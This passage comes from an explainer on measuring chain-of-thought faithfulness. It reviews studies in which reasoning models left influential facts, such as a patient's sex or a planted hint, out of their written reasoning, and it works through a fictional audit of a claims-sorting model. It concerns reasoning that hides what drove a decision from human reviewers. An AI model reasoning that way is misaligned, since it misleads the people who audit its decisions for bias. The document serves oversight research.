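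The final score is the rate of disclosure divided by R, capped at 1. If 2% of the correct runs disclose the influence of the patient's sex and R is 0.20, the score is 0.1. A score below 1 means that some influence went undisclosed. A score of 1 doesn't show that all influence was disclosed, because R is only a minimum and a model could score 1 by describing every fact in the prompt as influential.

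### Undisclosed influences on a diagnosis

Bürger and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and two Gemma 4 models, the larger with 31 billion parameters. The tasks were to diagnose thyroid conditions, diagnose other illnesses and work out which sport an athlete competed in. Each task had between 10 and 48 possible answers, so lucky guesses were rare. The researchers deleted one fact at a time from the prompt and sampled up to 2,000 chains of thought for each version of the prompt.

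On the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers that needed reasoning. Whether the record contained a query about the patient's use of thyroxine (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never disclosed either influence. They often repeated the patient's details in an opening summary, but the second model that judged them counted an attribute as disclosed only if a later step reasoned from it. Qwen3-8B's chains also left out much of the influence of age and sex in the other medical task, and all four models sometimes failed to disclose an influence.

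The two percentages are averages over patients for whom the attribute raised the rate of correct answers by more than 8 points, so they don't describe all patients. Choosing patients with large measured effects would normally exaggerate those effects. Bürger and colleagues avoided this by using one batch of chains to choose the patients and another to measure the effects.

Their interpretation rests on two assumptions. The first is that when the attribute is in the prompt, the model reaches the correct answer without using it at most as often as it answers correctly when the attribute is missing. This could fail if deleting a sentence has side effects, for example because a record that omits the patient's sex looks incomplete. The second is that an attribute with a substantial effect is one of the key factors behind the answer, which a good explanation should mention.

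The second assumption is debatable. In one published transcript, Qwen3-8B wavers repeatedly between two kinds of hypothyroidism, and a small influence could decide a case that close. The thyroxine query is also a strange key factor, because for both thyroid patients whose full prompts appear in the paper, the sentence states that there was no such query. A doctor could reasonably leave that out of an explanation. But an auditor looking for discrimination would want to know if a patient's sex decided close cases, whether or not it counted as a key factor.

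### Where the influence enters

The model might have taken the patient's sex into account only after finishing its written reasoning. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took chains that the model had written from prompts that omitted the attribute, and made it answer at 20 points along each chain to find the earliest point after which its answer stopped changing. They then added the attribute to the prompt at that point, holding the chain's text and internal states fixed, and gave the model a single pass to use it.

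The direct effect was only about 7% of the total effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. Most of the influence therefore seems to have passed through the reasoning, which puts these failures at level 2 or above. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because in most chains the probability of the correct answer rises in a sudden jump. The jump has usually happened by the chosen point, so a late addition can change little.

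Bürger and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the omissions. An attribute might subtly bias the steps towards an answer. The model might use it implicitly, for example by applying different normal ranges to men and women without saying so. Or it might reason about the attribute without writing that reasoning down. They point out that all three could also explain omissions where the model didn't need its reasoning. In two of the smaller models, some unmentioned hints led to answers that the model couldn't give without reasoning, so rationalisation doesn't explain every failure in the traditional hint tests either.

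### Incomplete or unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A chain of thought has to leave things out because it compresses computation spread across a large network into a few sentences, and omitting a hint doesn't make the rest of the account false.

Researchers gave three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters hints that used a professor's opinion, metadata or black squares marking an option. By the usual standard, about 80% or more of the chains that led to a hinted answer were unfaithful, but many of them still affected the answer. With Qwen3-32B, a larger model tested later, replacing the chain with dots changed the answer in 47 of 65 such cases on one set of questions with black-square hints. On another set with metadata hints, it changed the answer in none of 160 cases.

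Their mediation analysis is stronger evidence. For all three smaller models and all three sets of questions, a chain that didn't mention the professor made the professor's answer significantly more likely, even when the chain followed a question without the hint. This indirect effect was larger than the direct effect for Llama-3-8B on two sets, and smaller for Gemma-3-4B on two sets. The chains also lowered the probability of the other options, sometimes more than the hint did directly.

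The published examples show how this can happen. In one, the chain reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear of obstacles. In another, the chain reaches the hinted answer without discussing options such as glaciers and grasslands.

These results are good evidence that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer through the reasoning text. They are weaker evidence that the omission is harmless. Someone reading about the electrical path would think the model had misunderstood a phrase, and wouldn't know that a hint had pushed it towards that reading. "Incomplete" fairly describes an accurate account with something missing, but not an argument containing a false step that the model would probably not have made without the hint. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that the absence of hint words doesn't prove a chain unfaithful, and that claim holds.

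### Sampling until the hint appears

If chains omit hints because they are compressed, Zaman and Srivastava reason, drawing more chains should eventually produce one that mentions the hint. They sampled 128 chains per question and kept the n chains that ended in the hinted answer. If c of those mention the hint, the probability that a random selection of k chains includes at least one mention is

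faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. The reported figure is an average over questions.

With the professor's hint, faithful@16 came close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. Sampling more chains made little difference for the small models with metadata or black squares, but it raised Qwen3-32B's score with all three types of hint, most of all with the professor's. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is really incompleteness.

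Faithful@k rises with k whenever some chains mention the hint and others don't. If 40 chains end in the hinted answer and 4 of them mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.88. Someone who reads one of those chains still has a 90% chance of seeing no mention of the hint.

Repeated sampling is enough to explain Gemma's result. When Gemma wrote a single chain, always choosing the most probable token, it mentioned the professor in 17% to 20% of the relevant cases. If every chain had an independent 18% chance of a mention, 96% of batches of 16 would include at least one. Zaman and Srivastava argue that occasional, random faithfulness would produce similar growth for every type of hint, whereas the curves for metadata and black squares are nearly flat. But a curve would also look flat if it started from a very low rate. If one chain in 1,000 mentions the hint, faithful@16 is only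 about 0.016.

Errors by the judge could also inflate the result. In a check against 100 hand-labelled chains, the judge model missed 69% of real mentions and reported a mention in about 11% of the chains without one. If those false alarms were independent, about 85% of batches of 16 chains would appear to include a mention even if none did. The flat curves for metadata and black squares suggest that false alarms were much rarer there, but the argument depends on the professor's curve.

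The experiment also doesn't test whether token limits cause the omissions, because it sampled more chains rather than longer ones. Zaman and Srivastava considered asking for longer chains but thought that models might stop early anyway, or behave abnormally if forced to continue.

### What a needed chain has to reveal

These papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In both the diagnoses and the hint experiments, something in the prompt changed the answer largely or partly by changing the reasoning, but the model didn't mention it in that reasoning. An answer can therefore depend on the reasoning even when the reasoning leaves out what influenced the answer.

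A computation too long for the model to do internally must leave some trace in the text, but a bias can affect the answer without any written working. Suppose a diagnosis depends on five written judgements, and the model chooses whichever of two conditions wins at least three. Each judgement favours the first condition 50% of the time when the prompt omits the patient's sex and 55% of the time when the prompt includes it. Including the patient's sex then raises the first condition's wins from 50% to 59% of runs, and the excess fraction is about 0.16.

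In this example, the model needs every judgement that decides the outcome, but each one can look reasonable and none has to mention the patient's sex. A reader could study any single chain and find nothing wrong, because the influence appears only when comparing many runs that include the patient's sex with many that leave it out.

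## How should a measurement be set up and reported?

Comparing many runs requires small decisions, some of which can change the result as much as a real difference between two models would. A worked audit shows where these decisions arise. In this example, a benefits office wants an open-weight model to sort claims into eight categories, and its staff plan to read the model's reasoning whenever a claimant objects. The office, the model and their numbers are fictional, but the numbers attributed to named papers are real.

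### From a claim to a comparison

The office starts with the claim that "the model's reasoning is faithful", which is too broad for any one experiment. Narrower claims each need their own comparison:

| Claim | Comparison |
|---|---|
| The model needs its reasoning to reach its decision | Same prompt, with and without reasoning |
| The decision follows what the reasoning argues | Same prompt, different reasoning |
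| The prompt affects the decision only through the reasoning | Different prompts, same reasoning |
| One fact in the prompt influences the decision | Prompts with and without the fact, new reasoning for each |

The office decides to test whether, for claims like its own, the model usually needs its reasoning to reach its decision. It draws 200 past claims at random, because the result will apply only to the kind of claim it tests.

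For each claim, the auditors measure a drop, which is the probability of the model's usual decision with reasoning minus its probability without reasoning. They use a plain difference because a normalised score can rank claims misleadingly. Because they have the model's weights, they can use its own probabilities instead of a reference model's.

The auditors sample 50 chains of thought per claim to find the model's most common decision, then sample 50 new ones to measure how often the model makes that decision. Using the same chains for both steps would overstate that frequency. For example, if two decisions were equally likely, the more common one in a sample of 50 chains would make up about 56% of them on average, by chance.

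### Getting an answer without reasoning

There are three common ways to make a model answer without reasoning. The simplest is to tell it not to reason, as in Liu and colleagues' necessity test, but the model can still reason or put its working in the reply. Even Kurtulush's 32-token limit leaves room for working such as "48 / 2 = 24, 48 + 24 = 72".

The experimenter can instead supply an empty reasoning block, with nothing between the opening and closing markers. The prompt stays the same, but the model can still work through the problem in its reply. To prevent that, the experimenter can write the start of the reply, as Bürger and colleagues did with "The final answer is:".

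The auditors try all three (fictional results):

| Method | Replies that contain working | Usual decision without reasoning | Drop from 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 31% | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Empty reasoning block | 12% | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Empty block and prefilled answer | 0% | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The drop varies from 0.37 to 0.50 depending on the method, although the model is the same. The auditors use the last method because it leaves the model no room to write out reasoning. But a low probability could also mean that the unusual format confused the model. To check, they use the same format on 50 claims where the form already names the category, and the model gets 49 right. They also add up the probabilities of the eight categories. A total of only 0.6 would mean a 0.4 probability that the model writes something other than a decision next, such as a line break.

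Changing the prompt along with the reasoning makes a drop in the answer's probability hard to interpret. In Liu and colleagues' substantivity test, for example, the post-hoc model's ordinary prompt included the correct answer. The comparison prompt, which they had written for a different model organism, asked for reasoning about an unrelated task and didn't include the answer. A drop could therefore come from the new reasoning or from the missing answer.

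A control run can separate the effect of telling the model not to reason from the effect of removing its reasoning. The auditors add "do not reason" to the prompt but still supply the model's original reasoning. The rate of the usual decision falls from 0.92 to 0.90, so the instruction accounts for only about 0.02 of the drop seen when the reasoning is removed.

### Reading the answer

The office's categories include "housing grant" and "housing loan", which begin with the same token. Suppose the model gives "housing" a probability of 0.80, followed by "grant" with 0.25 or "loan" with 0.75. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its parts:

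housing grant: 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

housing loan: 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

The first token alone doesn't distinguish these decisions. If one category were "housing" alone, the calculation would also have to include the probability that the answer stops there. Capital letters and leading spaces can produce different tokens for the same answer, so the probabilities of those tokens need to be added together. Letter codes avoid most of these problems, but the auditors would then have to shuffle the options, because some models are biased towards a particular letter.

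With reasoning, the auditors sample decisions and count them. Without reasoning, they read the model's probabilities directly. Both measurements have to use the same temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. Bürger and colleagues sampled Qwen3-8B at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely. A split of 0.90/0.10 at the standard temperature of 1 becomes about 0.975/0.025 at 0.6. Comparing rates at 0.6 with probabilities at 1 would show a drop even if reasoning had no effect.

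Faulty answer extraction can create an effect too, if it damages one condition more than the other. Kurtulush's first draft reported that reasoning made models worse on MMLU and ARC Challenge. The scoring program had taken the first capital letter from A to D that stood by itself, so a response that discussed each option in turn counted as an A whatever it concluded. With correct scoring, reasoning made little difference on either test. (Kurtulush writes that the fault lowered the scores without reasoning, but as described it would mainly have lowered the scores with it.)

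In a later draft, a different fault in the program left special markers in the generated code, which crashed solutions that should have worked. Without reasoning, Qwen-2.5-32B scored 15.9% on HumanEval with this fault and 62.2% after it was fixed. All 15 comparisons between reasoning and no reasoning were statistically significant in the first draft, compared with nine in the corrected paper.

The auditors therefore read 100 replies from each condition by hand and count the unreadable ones separately. If the program can't read 4% of the replies with reasoning and counts them as some other decision, the measured drop could be up to 0.04 too small.

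### Claims, chains and the bootstrap

The fictional results differ sharply between two kinds of claim:

| Claims | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 that need a calculation | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 80 that don't | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| All 200 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The average drop of 0.50 doesn't describe either kind. Kurtulush found a similar spread on school mathematics. For Qwen-2.5-32B, reasoning added 43.7 percentage points on problems with one calculation step and 85.8 points on those with seven or more, though only 14 problems had that many steps. The office's claim is about what "usually" happens, so the share of claims with a large drop, 60%, tests it better than the average does.

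The auditors use the bootstrap to estimate how uncertain the average is. This method imitates repeating the audit with a new sample of claims. A computer draws 200 claims at random from the 200 in the sample, putting each one back after drawing it, so some claims come up more than once and others not at all. It includes all the runs for each claim drawn and calculates the average drop. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages range from 0.45 to 0.55.

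The audit has 10,000 measuring runs with reasoning, but they come from only 200 claims, and the 50 runs on each claim, called a cluster, mostly repeat the same information. Drawing individual runs instead of whole claims would therefore give an interval of 0.49 to 0.51, which is far too narrow.

Adding claims therefore narrows the interval more than adding chains per claim. Using one measuring chain per claim instead of 50 would widen the interval only from about ±0.05 to ±0.06. With 400 claims and one measuring chain each, it would be about ±0.045, using a small fraction of the compute. Many chains per claim are still needed to find each claim's usual decision or to conclude anything about a particular claim.

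The question isn't always the right cluster to resample. Angdembay and colleagues had about 3.8 chains per question, from different models. Resampling whole questions barely changed the interval for their language-model judge on wrong answers, from 0.633–0.721 to 0.633–0.726. But for their step-removal score, resampling whole combinations of model and subject widened the interval from 0.305–0.389 to 0.272–0.425. If the office's 200 claims came from 60 households, the auditors should resample households rather than individual claims.

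### Why small effects need a threshold

Suppose the office also wants to know whether a claimant's age influences decisions. The auditors delete the age from each prompt, sample new reasoning and compare how often the model gives a given decision with and without the age. With n chains for each version of a prompt, the difference has a standard deviation of up to 1/√(2n) from chance. For 50 chains that is 0.10, so an effect of 0.05 on a single claim would be hard to distinguish from chance.

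Bürger and colleagues sampled 1,000 chains per version, which reduces the figure to about 0.022. They studied only cases where the fact raised the rate of correct answers by more than 0.08. If a fact has no effect, chance produces an increase of at least 0.08 up to 14% of the time with 100 chains per version, but at most 0.018% of the time with 1,000.

Their disclosure score also divides by the effect, so it is especially unreliable when the effect is small. Suppose a fact adds 20 correct answers per 1,000 runs, and 10 of the correct runs disclose its influence. The score should be 10/20 = 0.5. But chance can easily shift the measured effect from 20 to 40 or to 0, which would make the score 0.25 or undefined. The threshold also excludes some facts that change the answer only when two answers were about equally likely.

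The 0.08 threshold applies to the effect of one fact in the prompt and suits 1,000 chains per version. It is not a cutoff for reliance. A full design would have needed 23 million chains for the thyroid task alone. Bürger and colleagues reduced that by starting with 200 chains for each prompt that omitted a fact and continuing only if the estimated effect was at least 0.03. This usually reduced the computation by a factor of two to five, but a case exactly at the 0.08 threshold had up to a 9% chance of being missed.

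### Keeping only correct answers

Many studies, including Bürger and colleagues' study of diagnoses, analyse only correct answers, which can change the result. Suppose the model's usual decision is right on 75 of the office's 120 calculation claims and on 75 of the other 80. The average drop is then 0.425 among the 150 claims it gets right and 0.725 among the 50 it gets wrong.

Auditing only correct decisions would make the model look less reliant on its reasoning and would leave out the decisions claimants have most reason to challenge. Angdembay and colleagues' step-removal score also behaved differently on right and wrong answers, so the auditors report results for both groups.

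### Checking that the decision follows the reasoning

A large drop shows that the model needs to write something, but not that its decision follows what it wrote. To test whether it does, the auditors look for claims where the model's chains led to different decisions. They take a chain that led to an unusual decision, cut it off just before it first names that decision, and make the model answer. The model then gives the unusual decision 81% of the time, compared with 9% in its ordinary runs. Because the model wrote the text itself in response to the same prompt, this test avoids most of the problems with unnatural edits.

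Keeping the reasoning and changing the prompt is harder. If the auditors paste the old reasoning under a new prompt, the network recomputes its internal states for every reasoning token, and those states can carry information from the new prompt to the answer even though the words of the reasoning are the same. To hold the states fixed, the auditors have to store them from the original run and reuse them, as Bürger and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues note that an attention mask isn't enough.

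### What different kinds of access allow

Storing internal states requires the model's weights. Evaluators of commercial models usually have less to work with:

| Access | What an evaluator can measure | What is out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Probabilities of whole answers, any edit to the prompt or reasoning, masks, gradients, stored states | Nothing covered here, apart from the cost |
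| Output probabilities | Answer probabilities with and without reasoning, if the provider allows direct answers; edited reasoning, if the provider accepts it | Masks, gradients and stored states; rare answers, if the provider lists only the likeliest tokens |
| Sampled answers only | The same comparisons, as rates over many runs | Small probabilities, except at great cost |
| Hidden or summarised reasoning | How answers change when reasoning is switched off or the prompt changes | Edits to the real reasoning, and whether it mentions a factor |

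With sampled answers, showing that a no-reasoning probability is below 0.01 takes about 300 runs in which the answer never appears.

Anthropic's models are one example of these limits. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, the blogger patrick (2026) found a long signature but no reasoning text in the logs of Anthropic's coding tool. Citing Anthropic's documentation, patrick says that users get a summary of the reasoning and need an enterprise agreement to see the full text. Editing a summary does not show how the model uses the original reasoning.

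Developers can send a block of reasoning back to the model in a later turn. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, starting with Claude Fable 5.1, the block is valid only if nothing before it has changed. This check is on by default for accounts created since August 31, 2026. The check guards against distillation, which Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes as covert campaigns to copy one model's capabilities into another.

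The check also prevents experimenters from keeping the reasoning while changing the question. Users can choose whether an invalid block causes an error or is dropped. If it is dropped, the model answers the new question without the old reasoning, and the experimenter could mistake the result for a large direct effect of the question.

Outsiders therefore depend partly on what developers publish. A system card, a developer's report on a model's tests before release, would be a natural place to report how much the model relies on its reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low, but readers can't infer from that how often the model needs its reasoning. OpenAI's study of base models came closer to measuring this by examining how well models reason without a chain of thought. For a released model, developers could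 most usefully publish its answers on named tasks with and without reasoning, along with the prompts.

### What a report must state

The office can now report a result that others can check. On 200 randomly chosen claims, the model gave its usual decision with an average probability of 0.92 with reasoning and 0.42 without it, a drop of 0.50 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.55, resampling whole claims). The drop was about 0.80 on the 60% of claims that needed a calculation and about 0.05 on the rest.

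Any such report should state:

- the exact claim, and how the evaluators chose the questions
- the model version, temperature and other sampling settings
- whose probabilities they read: the evaluated model's, a named reference model's, or rates estimated from sampled answers
- the full prompt for each condition, and the method for getting an answer without reasoning
- how the scoring program finds an answer, and how many replies it couldn't read in each condition
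- the number of questions and of chains per question
- any runs they left out, such as wrong answers, and any threshold, with the reason for it
- the probabilities with and without reasoning, as well as the score computed from them
- the uncertainty, and whether they calculated it from questions, runs or some larger group
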